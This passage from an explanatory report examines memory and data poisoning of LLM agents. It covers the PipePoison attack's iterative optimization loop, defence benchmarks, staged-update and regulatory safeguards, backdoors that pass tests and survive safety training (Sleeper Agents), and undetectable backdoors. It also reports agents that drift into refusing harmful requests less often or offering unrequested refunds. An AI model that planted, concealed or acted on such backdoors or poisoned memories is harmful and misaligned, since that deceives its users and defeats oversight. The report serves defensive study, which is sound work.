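Most of the attacks described so far use a fixed text or improve one property of it, such as its similarity to a likely request. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can fail. In a test of four earlier attacks, making the text easier to retrieve lowered the share of false claims that entered memory from 59.4% to 47.3%. The agents then rewrote the text and removed some of the words that had helped retrieval, which lowered the retrieval rate from 93.1% to 77.9%.

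Their attack, PipePoison, improves the text for all stages together:

1. The attacker sets up local copies of one or more agents and fills their memories with harmless entries on the subject.
2. The attacker runs the poisoned text through each copy and scores how well the claim survives saving, how easily the agent retrieves it, and how far it changes the agent's response.
3. A language model rewrites the text to improve the stage that is holding the attack back, and the attacker repeats the test.

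The attacker needs no access to the victim's agent. Preparing a text took an average of 4.6 rounds if the attacker had guessed the victim's setup correctly. For unfamiliar setups, it took an average of 15 to 28 rounds, depending on how the setups differed.

Across 12 combinations of agent and memory system, the attack changed the agent's later behaviour in 73.4% of cases, compared with 54.3% for the best earlier attack. It still succeeded in 58% to 64% of cases when every component of the victim's setup was new to the attacker.

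Zang and colleagues then tested eight defences. Each range below covers four experiments with different setups.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 67–73% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes statistically unusual text | Little change |
| Llama Guard | Looks for malicious instructions | 59–63% |
| GPT-5.4 detector | Looks for attempts to manipulate memory | 51–57% |
| Warning in the system prompt | Tells the agent to distrust memories | 53–61% |
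| A-MemGuard | Compares several lines of reasoning | 51–57% |
| Provenance labels | Mark memories from tools as untrusted | 51–56% |
| Conflict resolution | Finds and merges inconsistent memories | 41–48% |
| Preference for recent memories | Ranks older entries lower | 49–66% |

PipePoison still succeeded 41% to 66% of the time overall, even though the attacker had not adapted the text to any of these defences. An attacker who did might succeed more often.

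Conflict resolution helped most, which makes sense for false claims about things already recorded in the agent's memory. It would protect less against a false address for a new supplier, since the memory would contain nothing to contradict it. The preference for recent memories helped most when the agent had later saved many entries on the same subject, but it would favour the false entry on the day it arrived.

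Limiting the agents to one retrieved memory per request reduced the attack's success more than any of the eight defences did. PipePoison succeeded in 34% to 39% of cases, compared with 67% to 73% when the agents retrieved five memories. But an assistant limited to one memory would often lack information it needed. It might retrieve a colleague's address but not the note that the contract was confidential, and make a mistake as a result.

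These results are strong evidence against relying on a filter or a warning, but weaker evidence against strict controls on actions. Zang and colleagues did not test AM-Sentry, Memlineage, CaMeL or Fides. Their provenance labels resemble Memlineage's, but only led the agent to give untrusted memories less weight when it planned its response, so it could still act on them. A program that refuses to send mail to an address from an untrusted source doesn't depend on the agent's judgement of that source, provided the label is still attached to the address.

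Such a program controls only the actions on its list. In one PipePoison example, a web page falsely calls the attacker's server the official source for a software package. The agent saves this claim as an installation note and later recommends the server to its user. Memlineage is designed to let an agent use outside content to answer questions, so it could allow that recommendation. The user might then install the attacker's software by hand.

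## Freezing, staging and reversing what a system learns

Filters and checks on actions have to evaluate each new claim as it arrives. The third kind of closed memory mostly avoids this. The system either stops learning at release or keeps learning, but its developer releases the results only in tested versions. How well this works depends on which parts of the system stop changing.

### Four arrangements

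| Arrangement | What changes during use | What an outsider can still influence | How long the influence lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, no memory | Nothing | The current session, through text the model reads | Until the session ends |
| Fixed weights with memory | The memory store | Stored entries, and through them later sessions | Until someone removes the entry and everything derived from it |
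| Periodic reviewed updates | The weights, at each release | The training data for the next version | Until a clean version replaces the poisoned one |
| Continuous learning | The weights, all the time | The live system, soon after each contribution | Until later learning overrides it or the owner restores an old version |

Freezing a system limits how long an outsider's influence lasts, but it doesn't stop an attack that works immediately. A model with fixed weights and no memory can still read a stranger's email and forward a confidential file in the same session because the email told it to. Freezing also preserves whatever was in the weights at release. If an attacker planted a backdoor through the training data, every copy of the frozen model has it.

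Real products combine these arrangements. A ChatGPT account with the training setting on has a memory that changes from day to day, and its chats may also help train a later model.

The main advantage of periodic updates over continuous learning is that they leave time for checks. If a developer retrains a system once a month, someone can examine the new data and test the new version before anyone uses it. A system that learns continuously may act on a false claim before anyone checks it.

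### Locked and adaptive medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to decide how much a medical device that learns may change after approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), under US rules the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged. Software that retrains on data from new patients doesn't fit that expectation.

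The FDA's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* distinguishes locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result for the same input every time and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan might get a different reading a month later. Most of the AI devices the agency had authorised by then used locked algorithms.

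The paper also splits adaptation into learning and updating. The algorithm learns when it works out how to change, for example after new cases join its training database. It updates when the new version goes into use. A device can therefore learn all year while doctors keep using the same version, and the manufacturer can test the new one before the switch.

By this definition, an office assistant with fixed weights and a long-term memory isn't locked, because the same request can produce a different email after the memory changes. Most language models wouldn't be locked even without a memory, because they sample their output from a range of possible answers. A vendor who calls a model frozen may mean only that its weights don't change.

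### Change control plans

A manufacturer normally needs a new review for each significant change to a device. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan for an AI device should contain:

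- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including the combined effect of all the changes

The current edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), has the same three parts. Both editions are non-binding recommendations.

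The 2024 guidance gives the example of software that watches patients' vital signs in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. Suppose the original version detects 95% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most 2 percentage points from that original. The manufacturer must then show that every later version detects at least 93%, however many updates came before it. If the retrained software also turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new review before advertising that ability, because the plan didn't cover it.

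Several of the recommendations would also make poisoning harder. Test data should be separate from training data and generally come from different sites, so an attacker who controls one hospital's records doesn't also control the test. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original and the previous one. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not release the change. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should also explain how it will prevent people from maliciously adding or deleting data, and whether it has criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

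These last two points are questions for the manufacturer to answer, and the guidance doesn't say what would count as a good answer. It allows for devices that update automatically, but suggests that manufacturers define limits on how far the updates can go.

Only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one of these plans, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers who counted them call this a missed opportunity to improve devices. The other 751 devices can't change significantly without a new review, which leaves an outsider few chances to influence them after release.

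### Generative devices and borrowed models

The medical example is limited because the FDA's experience is with narrower software than a chatbot. The Congressional Research Service counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices and reports that none appears to be generative, meaning able to produce new text or images as language models do.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative devices and asked for comments. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the ways the agency thinks such a device can change, including changes to its underlying model, its prompts and how it retrieves information. A device could therefore change even if its manufacturer retrains nothing.

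Many medical devices that use generative AI also depend on another company's model. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the manufacturer may know little about how that model was built or trained, which makes errors hard to trace. An office that rents its assistant has the same problem, and even if it freezes its own prompts and memory, the assistant may still change when the vendor replaces the model.

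The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That may work for errors that appear in ordinary use, but it works much less well for backdoors, because a monitor has nothing to observe until somebody uses the trigger.

### The European rule

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. If such a system continues to learn after release, its developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The Act calls this influence a feedback loop. For example, a hiring tool might reject a certain kind of applicant and then learn from records in which nobody of that kind was ever hired.

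The article also requires protection against outsiders who try to alter how a system behaves. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. Another provision, Article 43, resembles the American plans. A change to a learning system does not require a new assessment if the developer specified it at the first assessment and documented it.

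An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Most office assistants are probably not high-risk systems, so Article 15 would not cover them. Article 15 also does not specify whether an assistant with fixed weights and a growing memory "continues to learn".

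### A staged update, step by step

Suppose a company retrains its office assistant every month on its employees' conversations and corrections. A cautious update could go as follows:

1. **Quarantine the new data.** The company keeps the month's conversations out of training for another 30 days and records where each came from. If an employee reports a fraudulent email in that time, the company can remove the conversations it affected. It also limits how much of the training set can come from any one sender.
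2. **Train a candidate.** The company trains a copy of the current model. Employees go on using the old version, so a failed experiment doesn't affect them.
3. **Test it.** The candidate answers a fixed set of questions that the company has never used for training. The company compares the score with those of the original model and the last accepted version, both overall and for important groups of questions.
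4. **Release it gradually.** At first the candidate runs in the background on real requests, and nobody acts on its answers. This is called shadow deployment. The company then gives the candidate to 1% of users, and later to everyone.
5. **Keep the old version.** The company stores the earlier weights, the matching memory and a list of the training data. It decides beforehand what would make it switch back.

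The same steps work for memory. The assistant could quarantine a new address until the colleague confirms it, and use the old one in the meantime.

A fixed test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers choose among many candidates by their scores on the same questions, they gradually select models that suit those questions. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this when they reuse test data. Replacing some of the questions helps, but if the replacements come from recent conversations, an attacker may have written some of them.

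### How a backdoor passes

A test finds a backdoor only if it contains the trigger. If a fraction q of ordinary requests contains it and the company draws n test questions at random from such requests, the chance that the test misses the trigger altogether is:

P(missed) = (1 − q)^n

A test with 10,000 questions has about a 90% chance of missing a phrase that occurs in one request in 100,000, and it would not contain a made-up string of symbols. If the phrase does occur once, a single wrong answer lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

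Quarantine doesn't help if nobody complains about the planted text within 30 days, and people have little reason to complain about text that has no effect until a trigger appears. Gradual release doesn't help much either, because an attacker who controls the trigger can wait until everyone has the new version. If the attack targets a single employee, a trial with a random 1% of users has a 99% chance of leaving that person out.

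These stages work better against accidents and clumsy attacks, such as a batch of corrupted data that makes the assistant worse at everything.

### How slow drift passes

Comparing each candidate with the original stops small losses from adding up over many updates, but an attacker can still concentrate the whole permitted loss on one target. Suppose the company accepts any candidate that scores within one percentage point of the original on its 10,000 questions, which allows 100 more wrong answers. If 100 of those questions concern one client, the assistant could get all of them wrong and still pass.

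Separate scores for each client would expose this. But the company has to decide in advance which groups to score, and the attacker may choose one that nobody thought of.

Somebody has to judge whether each change is right when it involves something the assistant is supposed to learn, such as which suppliers to trust. That is about as hard as deciding whether to believe the original email.

### Attacks that show only later

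A test can also miss an attack by ending too soon. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document, web page or code repository leads an assistant to store a made-up memory that influences later conversations. An assistant tested on the day it read the document may behave normally.

A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary followed this process in 2,614 simulated attack sequences on agents with memory. In an article in Stuff, the researcher names four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Some attacks looked much like normal behaviour until late in an interaction. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks in particular could escape evaluations of individual steps.

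Some agents behaved more suspiciously at one stage, less suspiciously at the next, and then carried out the attack. A week of good answers after a worrying one therefore doesn't mean that the problem has gone away.

The article gives no success or detection rates, so we can't tell how many of the 2,614 sequences a step-by-step test would have missed. The sequences were also simulated. Still, the result fits how memory poisoning works, since a poisoned entry has no effect until a request retrieves it.

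The article recommends testing whole sequences of interactions. For the office assistant, a tester could have it read a suspicious email, give it some unrelated work, and then ask it to write to the colleague. The number of runs grows quickly because each document may affect many different requests. Testing 100 documents against 100 later requests takes 10,000 runs, and more if the tester also varies the work in between.

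### Finding the cause

Monitoring what an agent does may be easier than judging what it has stored. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) examines the order in which an agent uses its tools. In the agents studied, a successful attack required the agent to look up a fact in memory and then send an email, and this sequence served as a warning sign.

The sign appears only if the agent retrieves addresses through a visible tool call. HERMES copies its memory into the context at the start of each session, so it could use a false address without any lookup. The sequence may also be too common in an office to be a useful sign, since an assistant might look up an address before every legitimate email.

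People who notice bad behaviour may repair the wrong part of the system. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, argue that people who run systems of several agents tend to blame the model and retrain it when the fault is in the memory. The retrained model would read the same false entry and make the same mistake. They warn that an attacker can exploit this confusion.

The owner can often tell whether the memory is causing a fault by running the same request several times with the usual memory and several times with an empty one, without changing the weights. If the agent sends the contract to the wrong address only when it has its usual memory, the fault is probably in the memory. If it misbehaves in both cases, the more likely causes are the weights, the instructions or something else in the context. The test requires a request that reproduces the problem, and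 one is hard to find when the behaviour depends on an unknown trigger.

### Deleting a memory and what came from it

Repairing the memory requires removing both the false entry and any copies the assistant made of it. Suppose the assistant saved a false address for the colleague in March, mentioned it in a weekly summary, copied it from the summary to a contact list, and included it in a procedure for sending contracts. Deleting the March entry leaves the other three in place. The assistant may later restore the deleted entry when it finds the address in its own summary but not in its notes.

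The number of copies can grow quickly. If the assistant uses each entry once, to write two more in the next round, one false entry has 62 descendants after five rounds (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32).

Searching for the address would find exact copies, but not entries that reword the claim. A talk at a conference held by OWASP (2026), a software security foundation, gives an invented example in which successive summaries describe a "long-standing" customer as in "good standing" and then as "approved". Someone who later deletes the first note would have no obvious reason to search for "approved".

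Provenance labels record which entries each new entry came from, so the owner can trace everything derived from a false one. But deleting every derived entry can remove a lot of correct information. For example, a weekly summary may draw on forty messages, only one of them false. If the company has kept the other 39, it would be better to delete the summary and have the assistant rewrite it from those.

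Restoring a copy of the whole memory from before March is simpler and removes derived entries that the labels missed, but it also erases everything the assistant has learned since, including genuine changes of address. The company could feed the later messages back in, but it would have to leave out the attacker's email and any other malicious emails it doesn't yet know about. Restoring the memory also can't recall a contract already sent to the attacker.

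### Removing poison from the weights

A model's weights are harder to repair than stored memories because they have no separate entry to delete. The surest method is to retrain the model without the poisoned data, starting from a version that was never trained on it. The owner has to know which data to leave out and still have a clean version. A company that retrains monthly and keeps its last three versions can't go back far enough if it discovers in September that an attack began in January.

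It may seem that the owner could just undo the bad update. As in the earlier formula, let d_t be what training subtracts from the weights in round t. If the poison arrived in round 5 of 20, the owner could add d_5 back:

θ_repaired = θ_20 + d_5

But this is generally not the model that clean training would have produced, because training calculated d_6 and every later step from weights that already included the poisoned change from round five.

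Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data without repeating the training. One simple method reverses the usual training step on the known poisoned examples:

θ_new = θ + η ∇L_poison(θ)

The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting those examples. The method can stop the model from reproducing the attacker's texts without removing the behaviour it learned from them, since other wordings may still trigger that behaviour. It also doesn't undo the effects of poisoned examples that the owner hasn't found.

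*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly generous amount of computation. Some of them had done well in other tests, such as those that check whether an observer can tell if a particular record was in the training data. Passing a privacy test therefore doesn't show that an unlearning method has removed the effects of an attack.

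### Backdoors that survive further training

Developers could instead try to train the bad behaviour away without finding the poisoned data. The best-known evidence against relying on this is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024; summarised in Schneier, *Poisoning AI Models*, 2024). The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. This backdoor survived the usual kinds of safety training.

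In the stage that Schneier describes, the safety training prompts said the year was 2023. The models already behaved well when given that year, so the training had little to correct and hardly changed how they behaved when the prompt said 2024.

The researchers also tried adversarial training, searching for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and training the models not to respond that way. This sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. The bad behaviour then appeared less often without the trigger, so the models looked safer than they were.

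Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, with full control of the training, so their study provides little evidence about how easily an outsider could plant one. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their developers. A backdoor planted through an ordinary poisoning attack may be less durable.

Newer results are mixed. In the poisoning experiments described earlier, further training on clean data slowly wore away the German backdoor, left the computer agents' malicious command almost unchanged, and strengthened the backdoor in the number lists. An owner who tries to repair a model this way can't assume it will help, and can't easily measure whether it did without knowing the trigger.

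### Drift without an attacker

A developer could exclude outsiders completely and let a system learn only from its own work. Nobody could then send it a false address, but its behaviour could still change in unintended ways.

Chance alone is enough. Suppose an assistant chooses between two equally good couriers, starting with equal odds. After every 100 choices, it sets its preference to match the shares in those 100. If it happened to use the first courier 54 times, it will choose that courier with a probability of 54% in the next round. Let D be the chance that two independent choices differ. On average, each round reduces it slightly:

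D_next = D × (1 − 1/100)

D starts at 50% and falls to about 18% on average after 100 rounds. Eventually the assistant uses only one courier, even though neither was better and nobody tampered with the record. The assistant lost variety because it kept copying a small sample of its own behaviour.

Agents that learn from experience usually try to repeat what worked, which can push their behavior in one direction. The attack in *MemoryGraft* exploits this tendency with false records of success, but genuine records can have a similar effect if the agent measures success poorly.

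In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined agents that improve themselves by changing their model, memory, tools or workflow. They found undesirable changes through all four routes, even in agents built on leading models of the time. In one experiment, a coding agent refused harmful requests much less often after it had built up a memory of its own earlier work. The paper also describes customer-service agents that learn from highly rated cases to offer refunds that customers haven't asked for.

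No attacker planted those memories, but the agents weren't sealed off, since their tasks and ratings came from outside. The results show that an agent can learn something its owner doesn't want even from genuine records. Signing each record or filtering out malicious text would not have helped.

The owner could find many such changes by comparing the agent with its original version, and could then restore an earlier memory. To decide which changes are mistakes, the owner needs information that the agent's own records don't contain, such as an accountant's review of the refunds or customer complaints. If the agent learns directly from the complaints, attackers can try to influence it by writing some themselves.

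## What can be guaranteed while a system keeps learning

Better filters make it less likely that an agent learns from a false complaint, but a good test score shows only that a filter stopped the attacks in the test. Mathematical guarantees are stronger because they cover every attack within stated limits, including ones nobody has invented yet. The same mathematics also shows that some guarantees are impossible.

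### Learning from a source lets it change something

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined what it means for one group of people to have no influence on what somebody else sees. They called this noninterference. Take the complete history w of everything that people have entered into a system, delete every input from group G, and run the system again on the rest. G does not interfere with a user u if u sees the same output both times, for every possible history:

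output to u after w = output to u after (w without G's inputs)

Suppose G is everyone outside the company who emails the office assistant, and u is the assistant's owner. If G does not interfere with u, deleting all the outsiders' emails from the history changes nothing the owner will ever see. The assistant could store the emails, but it could never use a date, a price or an address from them in anything it shows the owner. If it has learned anything usable from an outsider, there is at least one history in which the outsider's input changes its output, so an assistant that learns from outside email cannot be completely immune to it.

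This argument is correct, but it applies only to sources the system learns from, so an assistant can ignore outsiders and still learn from its owner. Goguen and Meseguer describe a similar policy, in which only one user, the security officer, can issue commands that change anyone's permissions. An address book could likewise accept changes only from its owner. The owner might still read a fraudulent email and type in the false address. Under the formal rule, this would not count as interference by outsiders, because deleting their emails from the history leaves the owner's typing in place. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that their model doesn't describe information that users receive outside the system.

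They also define a conditional version, in which a group's inputs have no effect unless some condition holds. For example, a rule could prevent an outsider's claim about a new address from having any effect until the owner confirms it. The assistant can then learn from outsiders, but the owner has to decide whom to believe.

Noninterference also rules out very small influences. SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, describes it as a rule that no action in one domain can influence later outputs in another. A language model samples its answers, so the rule would require their probabilities to stay exactly the same whatever an outsider does. If an outsider's email raises the chance of a misdirected contract from 0.1% to 0.11%, it breaks the rule, but the owner may reasonably accept the risk.

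### When too many examples are false

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit on how accurate a system can be if an attacker controls some of its training examples. If ε is the error rate the system must stay below, no learning method can guarantee this once the attacker's share of the examples reaches:

ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate below 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

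The proof describes two situations that produce identical training data. Suppose a company's assistant is learning to recognise genuine mail, and two unfamiliar agencies, A and B, write to the company. In one situation A is genuine and B is fraudulent, and in the other the reverse is true. The attacker supplies 100 of the 2,100 examples labelled "genuine", or 4.8%.

| Sender, in examples labelled "genuine" | If A is genuine | If B is genuine |
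|---|---|---|
| Known colleagues | 1,900 honest | 1,900 honest |
| Agency A | 100 honest | 100 planted |
| Agency B | 100 planted | 100 honest |

The totals are the same in both columns. The attacker does the same with the examples labelled "fraudulent", so those don't help either. The assistant has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it misjudges the 5% of genuine mail that comes from the honest agency. Neither collecting more examples at the same rates nor using a faster computer helps.

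This is a worst case, because Kearns and Li assume an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows both the correct rule and the learner's internal state. They also choose the mix of examples that suits the attacker best. Random mistakes are much less harmful. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient methods can reach high accuracy even when nearly half the labels are wrong, as long as the errors are random. Kearns and Li also show that, for many simple kinds of rule, a learner with enough data and computing time can meet its target if the attacker's share is below ε/4, which is 1.25% for a target of 5%.

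Staying below these limits doesn't protect against a backdoor, because the theorem concerns average error, which a rare trigger hardly affects. The 250 documents that made a language model produce gibberish were at most 0.0035% of its training text, far below 1.25%.

### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee for individual answers. The method divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and gives the answer that gets the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so an example that an attacker inserts or deletes affects one part and can change at most one model's vote.

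Suppose 250 models vote on whether a payment is suspicious. "Suspicious" gets 160 votes, "normal" gets 60, and "unclear" gets 30. Each vote that moves from "suspicious" to "normal" reduces the lead of 100 by two. After 49 changes to the training data, the result is at worst 111 to 109. After 50, it could be a tie at 110. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes a rule that breaks ties by picking whichever answer comes first in a fixed list. Under that rule, "suspicious" survives 50 changes if it comes before "normal" in the list, and 49 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

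The guarantee doesn't depend on recognising bad data. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't work on a model trained on clean data. But the guarantee applies to one answer at a time. If the vote on another payment is 130 to 110, up to nine changes can't alter the answer, but ten might.

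How much the method can guarantee depends on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they could guarantee the same share against nine. Each model sees only a fraction of the data, which may be enough to learn to recognise digits but not objects in photographs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each example in several models in a controlled way.

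This guarantee would be hard to provide for a large language model. To protect an answer against 250 planted documents however ties are broken, the winning answer needs a lead of at least 501 votes, so the developer would have to train at least 501 models even if they all agreed. Each would learn from about 0.2% of the text. The models would also have to vote on answers written in free text, where two correct emails may have almost no sentences in common. Voting would suit a narrower decision better, such as whether to trust a sender.

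### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy, described earlier as a way to stop a model leaking its training data, also limits poisoning. The training procedure typically caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total. An outsider can still choose the text that produces g_outsider in the update rule, but the cap limits that gradient's size and the noise partly hides its effect.

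The formal promise compares two training sets that differ in a single record. For every possible outcome of training:

P(outcome with one set) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome with the other)

Here ε is a limit on one record's influence, not an error rate. If ε is zero, the record has no influence, which is noninterference again. If an attacker changes k records, the limit applies once for each record, so the factor becomes e^(kε).

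Suppose ε is 0.1, and without an attack there is a 0.1% chance that training produces an assistant that trusts a certain fraudulent supplier.

| Records changed | Largest factor | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 148 | 14.8% |
| 70 | 1,097 | No useful limit |

The guarantee is strong against a few records but weakens quickly as their number grows. With 250 records the factor is about 72 billion, which is too large to be useful. To bring it back to 2.7, the developer would have to reduce ε to 0.004, which generally requires much more noise or much more data. Many practical systems also use a weaker guarantee that allows a small extra probability of failure, which also grows with the number of records.

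Unlike the limit on average error, this limit covers rare behaviour, because it applies to any outcome of training, including a model that leaks files when its input contains a certain phrase. But the noise also hides genuine lessons that appear in only a few records, such as a colleague's new address.

### How continued learning uses up the guarantee

Each of these guarantees covers a fixed set of training data. When a system keeps learning, an attacker has more chances to add to that data. An attacker who plants five examples a month will have planted 50 after ten months, more than the 49 that the vote of 160 to 60 can always withstand. The gradual attacks described earlier work in much the same way, by staying within a limit that applies to each round.

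A company could train only on the past year's data, so that poisoned examples drop out after a year. An attacker limited to four examples a month could then never have more than 48 in the training set. The assistant would also lose whatever it had learned from genuine messages more than a year old, unless newer messages repeated it.

Limits on an attacker's share of the data hold up better over time than limits on the number of examples, because the share stays the same if honest data grows as fast as the attacker's. But somebody has to enforce the limit, and the obvious way is to cap what each sender contributes. With a cap of ten examples per sender, an attacker who wants to contribute 50 needs only five email accounts. Requiring a verified identity makes this harder, but it also shuts out many of the strangers the assistant was supposed to learn from.

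Under differential privacy, the limit on a record's possible influence also grows each time the system trains on that record. If a company retrains 12 times with an ε of 0.1 and uses the record each time, the combined guarantee has an ε of 1.2. For ten records, the maximum factor by which they could together raise the probability of any outcome grows from about 2.7 to about 163,000. Their real influence may be far smaller, but the company can no longer guarantee that.

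These guarantees weaken when the system's output becomes training data. For example, the assistant might read an attacker's email and repeat the false claim in its own notes, which the company later trains on. In the earlier copying example, one false entry had 62 descendants after five rounds. Together they count as 63 records, so with an ε of 0.1 the largest factor rises from 1.11 to about 545. Voting has the same weakness. The email itself can reach only one of the 250 models, but notes derived from it may reach dozens.

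If a model trained with differential privacy writes new text without seeing the original record again, the guarantee also covers that text and anything trained on it. The guarantee weakens when the assistant has the attacker's email in its context while writing notes, because no noise then limits the email's effect on them.

Copying can also hide where a claim came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* argues that an attacker can disguise an untrusted origin through the agent's own summaries, through a trusted tool that repeats the claim, or by arranging for several sources to agree. According to Karunanidhi's summary in *Utility Under Attack* (2026), the paper proves that no defence based only on an entry's content or derivation history is safe against this. It proposes fixing each entry's origin when the system writes it and raising an entry's authority only after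 corroboration. The corroboration has to come from sources the attacker doesn't control, so an attacker with multiple email accounts is again a problem.

### A quota for untrusted memories

A system with long-term memory could also limit the influence of untrusted sources by capping how many of the entries it retrieves for a request come from them. Karunanidhi proposes such a cap after testing a different defence from his own product, Aegis, and finding that it did not work.

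The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides facts about a user in a long chat history. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a false answer. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the false answer was 15. The false exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory and reduced accuracy from 85% to 30%. Aegis's content filter, which had caught 83% of the hidden instructions in another test, let all 360 false exchanges through.

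Aegis also ranks trusted memories higher. Leaving out its minor terms, the score is:

score = w_s × similarity to the question + w_t × trust

Entries from the user's own conversations have a trust value of 0.7, and untrusted entries have 0. A false entry therefore outranks a true one if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × w_t / w_s. The false entries used the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32.

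| Setting | w_s | w_t | Similarity advantage needed | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 31.7% |
| Stronger | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.544 | 47.5% |

The default setting made no measurable difference. The stronger setting helped, but it blocked nearly all untrusted information, whether true or false. When Karunanidhi marked the correct evidence as untrusted and planted nothing false, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. The system usually answered that it didn't know, which is better than a confident mistake but of little use to someone who needs an address from a client's email.

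Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work in these conditions, and suggests a cap instead. Wording an entry to match the question can't overcome a cap, and a cap leaves some room for useful outside information. He has neither built nor tested it, and judging by his own figures, it would probably have to be strict. Aegis retrieved 15 entries per question, three of them false, so a cap of three would have changed nothing. Under the stronger setting, only about 1.3 entries per question were false on average, and accuracy was still far below 85%.

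Karunanidhi's cap applies to all untrusted entries together, so an attacker gains nothing by opening more accounts, but the attacker's entries can still take the reserved places from honest outsiders. A separate cap for each source would prevent one sender from taking all the places, but an attacker with three accounts could get three.

Even one place may be enough, because a model can base its whole answer on a single sentence. *The Price of Safety* (2026) mentions defences that answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combine the answers. This resembles voting among models, but it needs several independent memories of the same fact. If the user mentioned the 20 playlists once and the attacker planted the false number 15 three times, the false answer wins three to one. Capping untrusted entries at one would make this a tie, which the system could break in favour of the user's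 own conversation.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

These limits restrict people who supply data, but someone who trains the model for a customer has more power. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a provider to build a program for approving loans. The program passes the bank's tests, but the provider keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get an application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

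One of their methods works on any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The provider adds a routine that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its digital signature. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the normal answer. Forging a signature without the key is practically impossible, so the bank can't find a single application on which the altered and honest programs differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption, though nobody has proved it.

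A bank that examines the program's internals might notice the signature checker, because the method doesn't hide it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore describe a stronger kind of backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even one that uses the weights and all the training data. They prove this is possible for two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. The provider follows the training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer.

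| Kind of backdoor | Where it works | What the inspector may see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | Any classifier | The program's answers | One-way functions exist |
| Altered random numbers | Random Fourier features, a network using cosines | Weights and training data | Certain problems about grids of points (lattices) are hard |
| Altered random numbers | A one-layer network using ReLU, a common building block | Weights and training data | Finding a faint hidden pattern in random data is hard |

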